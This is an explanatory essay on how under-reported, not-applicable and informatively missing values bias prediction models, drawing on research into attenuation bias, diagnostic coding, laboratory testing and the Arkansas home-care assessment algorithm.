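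The flatter slope is an instance of attenuation bias, in which errors in a variable pull its coefficient towards zero. With one feature that has the same distribution in both groups, the fitted slope is

$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

In the example the ratio is 0.1875/0.234 = 0.8. Akpinar and colleagues prove that when a regression has several features and one is under-reported, that feature's coefficient keeps its sign, never grows in size, and shrinks further as more values go missing. The regression shifts weight to fully recorded features that correlate with the under-reported one. If hospital stays go missing, for example, emergency calls may get more weight.

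Suppose an agency selects the people with the highest predictions. If the features correlate positively and all raise the prediction, the agency will under-select the group with less complete records. In theory, the opposite can also happen when features correlate negatively, as visits to paediatricians and adult physicians do, but Akpinar and colleagues think this is uncommon in practice.

### Evidence from census, court and birth records

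To test the theory, Akpinar and colleagues took fairly complete datasets and replaced some values with zeros. In 2018 census data from California, they did this to between 10% and 90% of one group's entries in a single field. When the field was education or weekly working hours, the model selected too few people from that group among the highest predicted incomes, whether the group was women or men. They found the same pattern for the number of prior convictions in COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants. If the authorities record one group's offences more fully than another's, a model will tend to overestimate the first group's risk relative to the second's.

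These two tests used partly artificial outcomes, which the researchers generated to follow a straight line. A third test used real outcomes from a US county, recording whether child protective services removed a newborn from the family within three years. The researchers set the behavioural health fields to zero for mothers without Medicaid and retrained the model. When it selected up to 10% of families as high-risk, it picked Medicaid families about 10% more often than it had with the original records. It also picked more Black families, who were more often on Medicaid. The county's original data probably already lacked much of the private treatment, so the full effect of under-reporting could be larger.

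Who suffers depends on what happens to the families selected. If they are investigated for maltreatment, Medicaid families bear the extra scrutiny. The county model imitated a Pennsylvania programme that offers new parents voluntary support, and in that kind of programme, privately insured families whose need does not appear in the records would lose out.

### Why the usual repairs fail

Deletion and imputation both require knowing which values are missing, and with under-reporting the analyst doesn't know. To use either method, the analyst has to treat every zero as possibly missing. Akpinar and colleagues tried this in two ways, and also tried dropping the whole field.

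Dropping the field removes its useful information along with the false zeros. In the census data, women worked an average of 35.4 hours a week and men 40.1. Without the field, the model could not account for that difference, so it over-selected women for high income. In the county data, leaving out behavioural health reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and markedly increased the selection of Black families when the model selected fewer than about 7% overall.

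The researchers used multiple imputation to replace every zero in the conviction count with plausible values. Many defendants really had no prior convictions, so the procedure gave them invented ones, and the group with missing convictions went from under-selected to over-selected.

Deleting every record with a zero recovered the true coefficients but increased the disparity because, as in the worked example, new people's records still contain false zeros and the corrected line does not adjust for them. This repair is impossible with a yes-or-no feature. In the example, it would leave 300 people with the same recorded value and outcome, so there would be no slope to estimate.

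Akpinar and colleagues propose a repair for each of the two points at which the bias enters. At estimation they change the loss, the penalty that a training procedure tries to minimise. If $\ell(f,X,y)$ is the ordinary penalty for model $f$ on a record $X$ with outcome $y$, and $X^0$ is the same record with the under-reported field set to zero, the new penalty is

$$\tilde\ell(f,X,y) = \frac{1}{m}\,\ell(f,X,y) - \frac{1-m}{m}\,\ell(f,X^0,y)$$

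On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the false zeros, leaving the penalty the model would have had on the true record. At prediction, they replace each zero with $E[Z \mid X=0]$, the average true value among people whose record shows a zero, calculated separately for each group.

In group B of the example, 100 of the 300 people with a zero had the treatment, so the replacement value is 1/3 and the predicted need is 3.3. Group A's zeros are all true and stay at zero. The average prediction is now 5 in both groups. The replacement improves individual predictions less, since the 100 people whose treatment is missing get 3.3 instead of 10. If the agency can help only the 300 people with the highest predictions, it still chooses 200 from group A and 100 from group B, although 200 in each group need help. Other fields might help identify which people with zeros had the treatment, but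 this field alone can't.

Both repairs require the reporting rate $m$. An agency might get it from an outside source, such as private insurance claims. Without such a source, Akpinar and colleagues estimate it from the other fields and past outcomes. In the example, half of the people in group B with a need of 10 have a recorded treatment, so $m$ must be 1/2. The method assumes that values go missing purely by chance within each group.

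On the COMPAS data, the two repairs together reduced the disparities considerably, and the model's predictions fitted the outcomes as well as before or slightly better. The test was favourable because the researchers had erased values at random within each group, as the method assumes. In real records, whether people hide a value may depend on the value itself. Some pregnant women, for instance, falsely deny smoking in surveys because of the stigma. The researchers leave testing the repairs in real administrative systems to future work. Diagnosis codes in health records are one large source of such zeros.

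### When there is no value to recover

Imputation also makes sense only when there is a value to estimate. A not-applicable field, such as foot problems for the Arkansas amputee, has no such value. MCAR, MAR and MNAR all describe how a value relates to its chance of being missing, so none of them fits this case.

Drug trials formally separate the two situations. *One-step Outcome Imputation* (2026), a paper on trial statistics, follows international guidance in distinguishing an outcome that is missing because the trial lost touch with a patient from one that is no longer meaningful for the question, for instance because the patient switched to another drug. It uses a separate indicator for each. Under the strategy the paper considers, an outcome of the second kind counts as missing even if a nurse measured it. The statistician may still fill in a number, but must first decide what it should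 represent.

In machine learning, the clearest evidence that marking not-applicable values helps comes from computer security. A rating company scores organisations' email security from 0 to 100 using 40 checks, many of which do not apply to every organisation. An organisation that does not use a mail security mechanism has no result for the checks on that mechanism's settings. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, trained a model to predict the company's scores for 5,188 configurations. Its average error was 1.46 points with the check results alone, and fell to 0.78 when they added summary counts and markers showing which checks applied. The counts may account for part of the improvement. The model was also predicting the output of another program, whose formula may depend on which checks apply, so a model of human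 outcomes might benefit less.

Another test by Hanad and colleagues shows what happens when a program treats "not observed" as "not applicable". They hid some of the checks from the model and marked them as not applicable. With 22 checks left, about 2% of predictions moved by more than two points, but with 18 left, 69% did. With ten left, the predicted scores rose by 20 points on average. An organisation without a mail server has no mail server faults, while one whose mail server nobody has inspected may have many, and the marker made the uninspected server look like an absent one.

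Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, build the distinction into the way a neural network receives a table. The network turns each cell into a list of numbers, and NANO learns one such list for "not observed" and a separate one for "not applicable" in each column. If there is an estimate $v$ for an unobserved cell, with a confidence $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the network receives a blend:

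$$h = \alpha\,e(v) + (1-\alpha)\,b$$

Here $e(v)$ is the code for the estimate and $b$ is the code for "not observed". At zero confidence, every guess produces the same input, so a filler number cannot be mistaken for a measurement. Not-applicable cells have no estimate, but their code can include the reason, which the network takes from other columns. For example, "time since previous contact" does not apply to a bank customer nobody has ever contacted, and the reason is in the column that counts contacts.

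Leng and colleagues had trouble finding public datasets with confirmed not-applicable values, so they added artificial ones to about 14–17% of cells in three datasets. In soil data, for example, they added a "woodland type" field, which does not apply to sites without woodland. They compared NANO with a method that uses one code for both kinds of gap, testing how well each predicted hidden cells. In diabetes patients' records, NANO's separate codes reduced the error on numerical fields from 0.434 to 0.419 standard deviations and the share of wrong answers on categorical fields from 15.0% to 14.6%. In data on online shoppers, separate codes raised the categorical errors slightly, from 25.77% to 25.82%, but adding the reasons brought them down to 25.74%.

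These gains are consistent but small, possibly because the researchers made each artificial field depend on other fields in the same table. A network with a single code could often infer from those fields why a cell was empty. An assessment with no field for amputation lacks such a clue, and NANO could not supply one, because somebody has to specify which cells do not apply.

### Filling a gap with zero

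Even when a program detects that a value is unavailable, its designers still have to choose what to put in the gap. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three choices in a monitor for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The monitor estimates whether a task has gone wrong from warning signals such as complaints from the user or disagreement between repeated runs. When a signal is unavailable for a task, the designers can explicitly mark it as unavailable, substitute the signal's average, or substitute zero, which is also the value for "no sign of trouble".

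Filling with zero did worst. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of the monitor's quality, fell from 75.77% with markers to 71.31%. The monitor's chance of ranking a failed task above a successful one fell from 56% to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On a second set of tasks, with equal numbers of failures and successes, that chance fell from 74% to 48%. Filling with the average did as well as the marker on both sets.

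The monitor was weak on the first set even with markers, so the exact figures there deserve little weight, but the direction is the same on both sets. Replacing a missing signal with zero pushes the estimate towards "nothing wrong", while replacing it with an average pushes the estimate neither way. A marker can improve on the average only if a signal's absence helps to predict failure, and in these tasks it apparently did not. Designers can use a marker or an average only if the program has a record of which signals were unavailable. Under-reported data lacks that record, and Akpinar and colleagues had to estimate how many zeros were false before they could correct for any.

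## Uncoded diagnoses and the clinical models trained on them

Hospitals and general practitioners record diagnoses as codes, many of them from the International Classification of Diseases. In its tenth edition, E11 means type 2 diabetes. Researchers count cases by searching for the code, and developers train models on it. A record without E11 usually looks the same whether the patient doesn't have the disease or has it but nobody diagnosed or coded it. Researchers can measure this under-reporting by comparing codes with patients' charts, test results or interviews.

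### How an illness becomes a code

An illness is coded in the record only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor looks for the illness, recognises it and names it, and somebody enters that name as a code. A case can go uncoded because of a failure at any of these steps.

Some people do not see a doctor when they are ill. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* (Ford, Rooney and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of influenza, which leaves no diagnosis on file if the patient stays at home. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (Williams, 2021) cites estimates that up to half of Americans may have no contact with health services in a given year. Many others get care from several organisations that do not share records.

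A condition can go unrecorded even when the patient sees a doctor. Diabetes can begin without symptoms, so a doctor who orders no blood test is unlikely to find it. Doctors may hesitate to give a diagnosis of a distressing or stigmatised condition, such as dementia, and may enter a symptom instead. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025) similarly reports that clinicians felt uncomfortable asking about patients' social circumstances and that the records lacked standard fields for the answers.

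Herrett, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Data Resource Profile*, describe how patient information is coded for the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database of anonymised records from British GPs. Practice staff choose from more than 96,000 codes or type a note. Notes often identify the patient, so the standard research database leaves them out, along with any diagnosis recorded only there. If a hospital makes a diagnosis, someone at the practice has to enter it by hand.

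In Spanish hospitals, trained coders work from the discharge summary and have not seen the patient. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026) explains that a summary may omit conditions that had little to do with the admission. If a woman with diabetes comes in with a broken hip and the surgeon writes only about the hip, the coder will not know to code her diabetes.

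Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) note in *Biases in electronic health record data* that reimbursement policies can also influence which billing code a visit gets. They cite research finding that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses, presumably because doctors were looking for it more often rather than because illness had suddenly risen.

### Hidden missingness

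A doctor who looks for a disease and doesn't find it rarely enters a code for that result. Researchers therefore have to use a method Williams calls "looking for yes", in which they count patients with the code as having the disease and everyone else as not having it. Williams uses the term "hidden missingness" for a condition that a study labels "absent" although no doctor investigated it. An absence label is a "weak no" or a "strong no" depending on the strength of the information behind it.

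Williams illustrates the difference with 79,354 diabetes patients at one American healthcare organisation. Researchers had between 2 and 1,437 contacts from which to reconstruct each patient's history, with a median of 22. A blank for depression is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it after two contacts and considerably stronger evidence after several hundred, but the dataset records both as zero. The number of contacts matters less for hypertension, which is common and permanent, than for depression or shortness of breath, which come and go.

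Hidden missingness can also create a false link between two conditions. People who frequently see doctors have more chances to get a code for depression and one for shortness of breath, so the two codes can occur together even if the conditions are unrelated. Researchers can adjust for the number of contacts because it is in the record, although Williams warns that this becomes difficult when only some of the conditions depend on that number.

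Some researchers try to make patients comparable by counting only codes from a fixed period, often the two years before the study starts. When Williams applied a two-year limit, the median number of contacts fell from 22 to 4, and the number of patients with a history of depression fell from 19,812 to 16,901. The number with a past heart attack fell from 6,516 to 5,362, which means the limit misclassified 1,154 people with a recorded heart attack as never having had one.

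Another option is to study only patients with plenty of data. In these patients, a missing diagnosis code is stronger evidence that the condition is absent, but they also tend to be sicker. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A model trained only on full records would learn mostly from people unlike those with sparse records.

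### How often the code is missing

A validation study compares codes with a more trustworthy source, called the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whose record has the code, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whose record lacks the code. Ford and colleagues collected 16 studies of how well family doctors recognised and recorded anxiety, depression and dementia. The table below shows five of them and the diabetes study by Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues. The last column applies Bayes' rule to patients with no record of the condition, assuming that 20% of all patients have it.

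| Condition and setting | What counted as a record | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of the condition with no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 816 Dutch patients | Code, medication, referral or note | Diagnostic interview | 16.5% | 97.2% | 17.7% |
| Anxiety, 666 Catalan patients | Code | Diagnostic interview | 32.0% | 90.0% | 15.9% |
| Depression, 816 Dutch patients | Code, medication, referral or note | Diagnostic interview | 43.0% | 94.4% | 13.1% |
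| Depression, 694 English patients | GP's rating and patient records | Screening questionnaire | 33.3% | 88.5% | 15.9% |
| Depression, 36 studies pooled | Chart or doctor's questionnaire | Interviews and questionnaires | 36.4% | 83.7% | 16.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes, 1,568 Madrid admissions | Code | Laboratory results | 79.3% | 98.5% | 5.0% |

The Catalan study is the only one of the five mental health studies that tested codes alone. If 200 of 1,000 patients have anxiety, doctors code 64 of them and leave 136 uncoded. Of the 800 without anxiety, 720 have no code, so 136 of the 856 uncoded patients, or 15.9%, have anxiety. The rate among all 1,000 patients is 20%, so a missing code is very weak evidence that a patient doesn't have anxiety.

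The code is also unreliable when it is present, since 80 of the 144 patients who have it do not have anxiety. If an agency gave extra help only to patients with the code, it would help 64 people with anxiety and 80 without it, and turn away 136 who have anxiety.

Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as illness. An interviewer working through a list of criteria can find mild anxiety that a GP noticed and decided not to label. But the Dutch researchers also accepted medication, referrals and notes as evidence that the GP had recognised anxiety, and still found such evidence for only one patient in six.

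The dementia studies reported sensitivities from 38.3%, in a pooled analysis of 23 studies, to 64.5%, in Glasgow nursing homes. Two of the British studies compared the number of people on GPs' dementia registers with the number expected from national estimates. Their figures, 45.4% and 41.6%, describe only a shortfall in the total, because the researchers did not check individual patients.

### Physical illness

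Doctors can diagnose diabetes from a blood test, and its codes are more complete. Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues took 800 admissions with the E11 code and 800 without it from public hospitals in the Madrid region between 2016 and 2025. Two reviewers, who did not know which admissions had the code, searched each patient's records for laboratory results that met the American Diabetes Association's criteria. After exclusions, they found such results for 749 of the 787 coded admissions and 51 of the 781 uncoded ones.

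After weighting the figures and adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated the sensitivity of the E11 code at 79.3%, which they regard as a lower bound. On that estimate, about 226,000 admissions over the ten years involved diabetes with no E11 code. The unweighted sensitivity, 749 of the 800 admissions with confirmed diabetes, or 94%, is too high because the researchers sampled equal numbers of coded and uncoded admissions, whereas uncoded admissions in the hospitals outnumbered coded ones by about four to one. Each missed case in the sample therefore represents about four times as many admissions as each coded case.

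They conclude that a missing code cannot be taken as evidence that the patient does not have diabetes, which is slightly too strong. By their own estimates, 23.2% of all admissions involved type 2 diabetes, but only 6% of those without the code did. A missing code is therefore good evidence that a particular patient does not have diabetes, but anyone who used the codes to count the region's admissions with diabetes would miss about one in five.

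The same sampling problem affects *Clinical Validation of Type 1 Diabetes Coding in Hospital Discharge Records* (2026), a study of one Madrid hospital that reported a sensitivity of 100%. The researchers compared 384 admissions coded for type 1 diabetes with 384 without the code, and found no missed cases in the uncoded group. But the hospital had about 244,000 uncoded admissions and only 1,324 coded ones. Given the study's margin of error, up to 1% of the uncoded admissions, or about 2,400, could be missed cases. That is more than all the coded admissions, so the true sensitivity could be far below 100%.

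*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 validation studies covering almost every kind of illness. Sensitivity varied widely, with the middle half of the estimates between 44.0% and 91.4%. Specificity was more consistent, at 90.0% to 99.6%. The middle half of sensitivities ran from 70.4% to 99.9% for cancers. For hormonal and metabolic diseases, including diabetes, it ran from 18.4% to 93.6%, though only seven studies covered this group. A developer therefore needs a figure for the particular condition and type of record rather than a typical one.

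More than half of the studies in the review used medical charts as the reference standard, which can make codes look more complete than they are. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (2026), a chart review at the University of California, Los Angeles, found sensitivities above 80% for all 23 conditions it covered. But if no doctor looked for a condition, it will be missing from both the codes and the chart, and reviewers will count the patient as correctly uncoded. In the Catalan study, researchers interviewed patients, so they could find anxiety that no doctor had noticed. The difference between 80% and 32% may partly reflect where researchers looked for the illness, as well as how well doctors coded it.

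Researchers can also lose cases even when the codes are in the record. Many count a patient as ill only if the code appears at least twice, to exclude mistakes and suspected diagnoses that were never confirmed. In the Los Angeles records, this rule removed 17% of patients with a blood cancer code and 65% of those with a colon polyp code. Some of these patients will not have had the condition, but a doctor who finds and removes a polyp may have no reason to code it again. Ford and colleagues observe that researchers often check how many of their coded cases are real but rarely how many real cases they miss.

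In Madrid, estimated sensitivity rose from 70.5% in 2016–2020 to 80.6% in 2021–2025, although the increase could be due to chance. Campbell and colleagues found that the number of published validation studies has declined since 2021. They warn that language models and clinical decision tools trained on diagnostic codes can inherit errors in those codes, which are hard to detect and correct afterwards.

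### Studies that treat no code as no illness

Herrett and colleagues tell CPRD users that they must interpret the absence of a disease code as the absence of the disease, and that this may reduce sensitivity. This interpretation is the closed-world assumption, and users adopt it because the database offers no alternative. By 2015, researchers had published more than 1,000 peer-reviewed papers based on the CPRD and its predecessors.

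Researchers who test prediction models also assume that patients don't have conditions missing from their records. In *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested five models that predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They applied the models to women's records in nine databases from the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. If a woman's record didn't list a condition such as diabetes or hypertension, they assumed she didn't have it. They entered missing smoking status as "never smoker" and missing family history as none. They left out blood pressure and cholesterol measurements, which insurance claims rarely include.

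One of the models, CHADS₂, assigns one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and age over 75, and two for a previous stroke. A woman whose hypertension and diabetes are uncoded therefore scores two points too low. Doctors use such scores to decide who should take anticoagulants, which reduce the risk of a stroke, so the error could leave her without treatment.

The assumption is easier to defend for some of these blanks than for others. Every woman in the study had at least two years of records and a diagnosed heart condition, so doctors had probably checked her blood pressure, and a blank for hypertension was fairly strong evidence that she didn't have it. But insurance claims rarely record smoking, so in those databases "never smoker" often meant only that the insurer had no information.

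If a database lacks smoking status for everyone, entering "never smoker" leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Reps and colleagues also recalibrated each model to each database, which corrects the average prediction. But if a database records smoking for only some patients, a smoker whose status is recorded gets a higher predicted risk than an otherwise identical smoker whose status is missing. Recalibration cannot distinguish the second smoker from people who never smoked.

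In the six databases with enough data, the models' average c-statistics were between 0.57 and 0.63. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has a stroke above one who does not, and guessing gives 0.5. The study had no version of the records without blanks, so we can't tell how much of the models' poor performance came from them.

### Adjusting an analysis for missing codes

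Ford and colleagues use an invented example to show how missing codes weaken the apparent link between two illnesses. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have condition B. Condition A affects 60% of them and 20% of everyone else, so it is three times as common in people with B. Doctors code 85% of B cases and 60% of A cases. They also wrongly code 3% of people without B as having it, and 5% of people without A.

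In the records, 1,120 patients have a code for B, and about 366 of them, or 33%, also have a code for A. Among patients without a code for B, 16% have a code for A. An analyst who trusted the codes would conclude that A is only twice as common in people with B as in people without it.

Ford and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Bayesian model. They combined the data with prior information about how often doctors miss each condition and how often they code it wrongly, then estimated the link between the true conditions. In 24 simulated datasets, ordinary regression mostly underestimated the link, with narrow margins of error that excluded the true value. The Bayesian estimates had wider margins, which included the true value in all but one case.

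In the simulations, the researchers knew the error rates because they had created the errors themselves. They then studied 93,120 patients in the CPRD, half of them with a dementia code, and looked for other entries in the record that predicted dementia. They found no published error rates for most of these entries, so they applied the same rates to all of them and tried two sets of rates. One set assumed that doctors record 95% of true cases, and the other assumed 85% and slightly more false codes.

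The results depended heavily on that choice. In the ordinary regression, a code for behaviour change multiplied the odds of dementia by about 6. With the milder error rates the figure was 13, and with the more severe ones it was about 220. No independent source could show which was closest to the truth. Even the more severe error rates were optimistic for depression, one of the predictors, which doctors in the studies above recognised in fewer than half of cases.

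The correction also did not make the predictions more accurate, because it strengthened nearly all the links without changing how the model ranked patients. Ford and colleagues expect separate error rates for each condition to help. That seems plausible, but better rates would still not identify which patients without a depression code are depressed. The method also assumes that patients whose illness is coded resemble those who have the same illness but no code, which the researchers call implausible.

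### Why ordering a test can predict more than its result

Missing laboratory results are easier to notice than missing diagnoses. Any completed test should have a result on file, so a missing result usually means that nobody ordered the test. When the absence of a test helps predict what happens to the patient, statisticians call this informative missingness.

Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, using 272 kinds of test to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that simply having a test ordered was associated with survival for 233 of the tests. Patients who had a test ordered were usually less likely to survive, especially for tests such as blood gases. For 22 tests, including cholesterol, they were more likely to survive, because doctors order those tests at routine check-ups.

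The timing of an order could matter more than the result. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors who order a blood test in the middle of the night are usually worried about the patient. The record rarely has a field for that worry, but the time of the order partly indicates it.

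Agniel and colleagues had up to two kinds of information about each test, its results and the timing of its orders (hour, day of the week and interval since the previous test). For 174 tests, at least one kind improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of these tests. The researchers deliberately used very simple models for this comparison, and a model that included patients' diagnoses and medication might gain much less from the timing.

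*A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* (Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues, 2019) used indicators of whether a patient's results were missing for each of 36 laboratory tests. A model given only these indicators, without the test results, predicted death within 30 days of discharge with a c-statistic of 0.68. Adding the indicators to an established severity score raised the average c-statistic from 0.64 to 0.73.

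The markers' share of the variables kept by an automatic selection procedure rose from just under half on the first day of the stay to more than 60% on the third. Sharafoddini and colleagues suggest that doctors give almost everyone the same tests on the first day and later choose tests according to how the patient is doing. They conclude that a model with these markers learns from medical practice rather than from physiology.

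As tests of accuracy, both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their data come from Boston hospitals between 2001 and 2012 and practices differ at other hospitals. The underlying problem is still relevant to anyone who fills such gaps with estimates. *Imputing missing laboratory results may return erroneous values* (2023) challenges the usual assumption that the results of unordered tests are missing at random. If doctors skip a test because they expect a normal result, an estimate based on patients who had the test will tend to be too abnormal.

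### When the model changes what doctors record

A model that uses the absence of a test as a predictor works only as long as doctors keep ordering the test for the same reasons. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses cholesterol as an example. GPs often don't measure it in patients who seem to have a low risk of heart disease, so a model can learn to associate a missing measurement with low risk. If GPs then find out that cholesterol affects the model's predictions, they may measure it in more people. Patients without a measurement will then differ from those who went unmeasured before, but the model will still treat a missing measurement as a sign of low risk.

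Groenwold tested this on simulated data for 20,000 people. Each had one risk factor that doctors could measure and another that nobody measured, and about 34% developed the disease. Doctors measured the first factor in about half of the people, mostly those whose risk was higher on both factors. Groenwold trained one model that used a missingness indicator and another that filled the gaps by multiple imputation, then applied both to 20,000 new people under four patterns of measurement.

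| Who has a measurement when the model is in use | c-statistic with a missingness indicator | c-statistic with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people at higher risk, as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | Not possible |

As long as doctors' habits stayed the same, the indicator was better than complete data, which gave 0.663. The gap carried information about the unmeasured factor because doctors had considered that factor when deciding whom to test. Once measurement became random, the gap no longer carried that information, but the model still gave everyone with a gap the risk of about 20% it had learned in training. Their true average risk was now 34%.

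Even measuring everyone, which seems harmless, caused a problem. The model ranked people as well as one trained on complete data, but its predictions were about ten percentage points too high on average. In its training data, doctors had mostly measured people they were worried about, so the model had learned to treat a measurement as a sign of higher risk.

The comparison probably makes imputation look better than it would be in practice, because Groenwold used the outcome to help fill the gaps, apparently in the test data as well, and a doctor making a prediction doesn't yet know the outcome. Part of the drop to 0.541 was also unavoidable, since no method can recover a risk factor that is missing at random for half the people if the other data contain no information about it. The simulation shows how the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real hospitals.

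The case for using the signal is that it carries real information, often available nowhere else. Agniel and colleagues object to treating such patterns as noise, because they reflect the doctor's experience and examination of the patient. Removing the marker also does not make the data neutral. In Groenwold's simulation, imputation gave worse predictions than the marker as long as doctors' habits stayed the same.

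Sharafoddini and colleagues point out that markers for missing tests may carry the biases of the doctors who order the tests. If doctors take one group's symptoms less seriously and order fewer tests, the model will tend to rate that group as healthier. It will tend to do the same for people who have trouble getting an appointment. Agniel and colleagues add that a model built on one hospital's routines might be useful only at that hospital.

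Whether the marker is useful depends on the model's purpose. A researcher comparing death rates between wards can use it to allow for how ill the patients were, provided the wards order tests in similar ways. It is a poor choice for a program meant to alert doctors to patients they have overlooked. Those patients have few tests because nobody was worried about them, and the missing tests would make the model less likely to raise an alert.

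Groenwold thinks the signal is more likely to last if the model runs inside the hospital's software and doctors do not know which variables it uses. Doctors who use a printed score chart can see that it includes cholesterol and may change whom they test. But a doctor who does not know that a low score rests on missing tests cannot tell when to distrust it. Hiding the variables also does not protect the model from other changes, such as a new policy of testing everyone on admission. A hospital can watch for such changes by tracking how often doctors order each test and rechecking the predictions when the rate changes.

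## Disability assessments with no place for the relevant fact

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has little use of her hands. When she joined Arkansas's home-care programme in 2008, a nurse gave her 56 hours of help a week, the maximum. By 2016 the state had replaced the nurses' judgement with a computer program, the same one used to process the amputee's answer about foot problems. An assessor asked Dobbs the usual questions, entered her answers and told her she would now get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Lawyers who later examined the program found several faults, only some of which involve missing information.

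### How answers became hours

*ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, describes the change. Before 2016, a nurse visited, asked questions and set the hours. Afterwards, a nurse still asked questions but no longer had any say in the hours. The new assessment had more than 280 questions and was designed by interRAI, an international non-profit group of health researchers. Many of the answers were ratings, from 0 for a person who manages a task alone to 6 for one who depends on others completely. An algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups. The state had set a fixed number of weekly hours for each group, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

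The algorithm works like a flowchart, so one wrong answer can send a person down a different branch. In a scoring system that adds up points, the same error usually changes the total by a point or two. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, found that a rating of 3 instead of 4 on one of a handful of items could take away dozens of hours of care a month. He also believed that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving them to another group. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who began developing these algorithms in the 1980s, denies this.

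In May 2016 the state reviewed the programme and found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours, but produced no figures on the size of the gains or losses. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had received at least 40 hours a week and lost 20% to 60% of them. This suggests that the most disabled people lost the most hours, although people with large cuts are also the most likely to call a lawyer.

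### Feet and wheelchairs

The amputee's answer is an unrepresented absence, because "none" stood for "not applicable". It is less clear whether the answer did harm. Legal Aid's list of factors that affected the hours does not include foot problems, though the list is incomplete, and De Liban's account does not say whether this person lost hours because of the answer.

Official guidance can require the same kind of answer. *InterRAI Coding* (2026), the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' guide for assessors, explains how to rate the balance of someone who cannot walk. Difficulty standing up and difficulty turning round each get a 4, the worst rating. Unsteady gait gets a 0, "not present", because a person who does not walk has no gait. If a program added the three ratings, someone who could barely walk and had all three problems every day would score 12, while someone who couldn't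 walk at all would score 8. The program could avoid this by first checking whether the person walks, much as Codd proposed inferring from one field that another does not apply.

Canada's health information institute, CIHI (2026), tells assessors to record some unknown answers as "no". If nobody can confirm where a person lived before entering home care, the assessor should, in exceptional circumstances, answer "no" to the questions about past stays in institutions. Yet the same form has separate codes under sex at birth for a person who declined to answer, one who was asked but did not know, and one whose sex is unknown. Under gender identity, it also has a code for "not asked". The designers knew how to record why an answer was missing, but provided codes for this in only some of the fields.

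The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) describes another Arkansas case, in which an assessor recorded that a man with two amputations had no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. The assessor may have used the form correctly, although the newspaper calls this a mistake. Under Missouri's guide, assessors rate the "locomotion" of a person who only wheels by how well they manage once in the chair. A man who wheels himself around unaided therefore gets the same rating as one who walks unaided. CIHI applies similar rules to hearing aids and glasses.

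Rating people by what they can do with their aids makes sense for some purposes. Someone who hears well with a hearing aid doesn't need a carer to repeat things. But a wheelchair user may need someone to lift him into the chair every morning, and a rating that covers only what he can do once seated omits that need.

This differs from the foot-problems case because the rest of the form can reveal the disability. Missouri's assessors rate walking separately and enter an 8, "activity did not occur", for a person who gets around only by wheelchair. (An 8 can also mean that the person could have done the activity but had no occasion to in the past three days.) A program that reads both the walking and locomotion items can tell the two men apart. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Upturn, compared the algorithms that four states and Washington, DC, use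 to decide who qualifies for home care. All five use the locomotion item, but only two use the walking item, so the other three leave out a fact that is already on file.

In Arkansas, the mobility answer may not have mattered either. The physical abilities on Legal Aid's list are moving in bed, using the toilet, getting on and off it, and eating. If the man needed lifting, his rating for getting on and off the toilet should have reflected that.

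### Diabetes and cerebral palsy

The nurse could record diabetes on the assessment form, but the state's software supplier used a version of the algorithm that did not count it, so a better form would not have helped. This is an omitted variable, meaning a relevant fact that a formula leaves out, rather than an unrepresented absence. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries. The programme had a cap of 8,176 people at about that time, so if it was full, that would be about 1,550 people.

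The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. This was an ordinary software error, because the design counted the condition but the program didn't follow the design. Douglas Zimmer, the supplier's president, accepted that this was the company's mistake, but said the company had believed that the version without diabetes was the right one to use.

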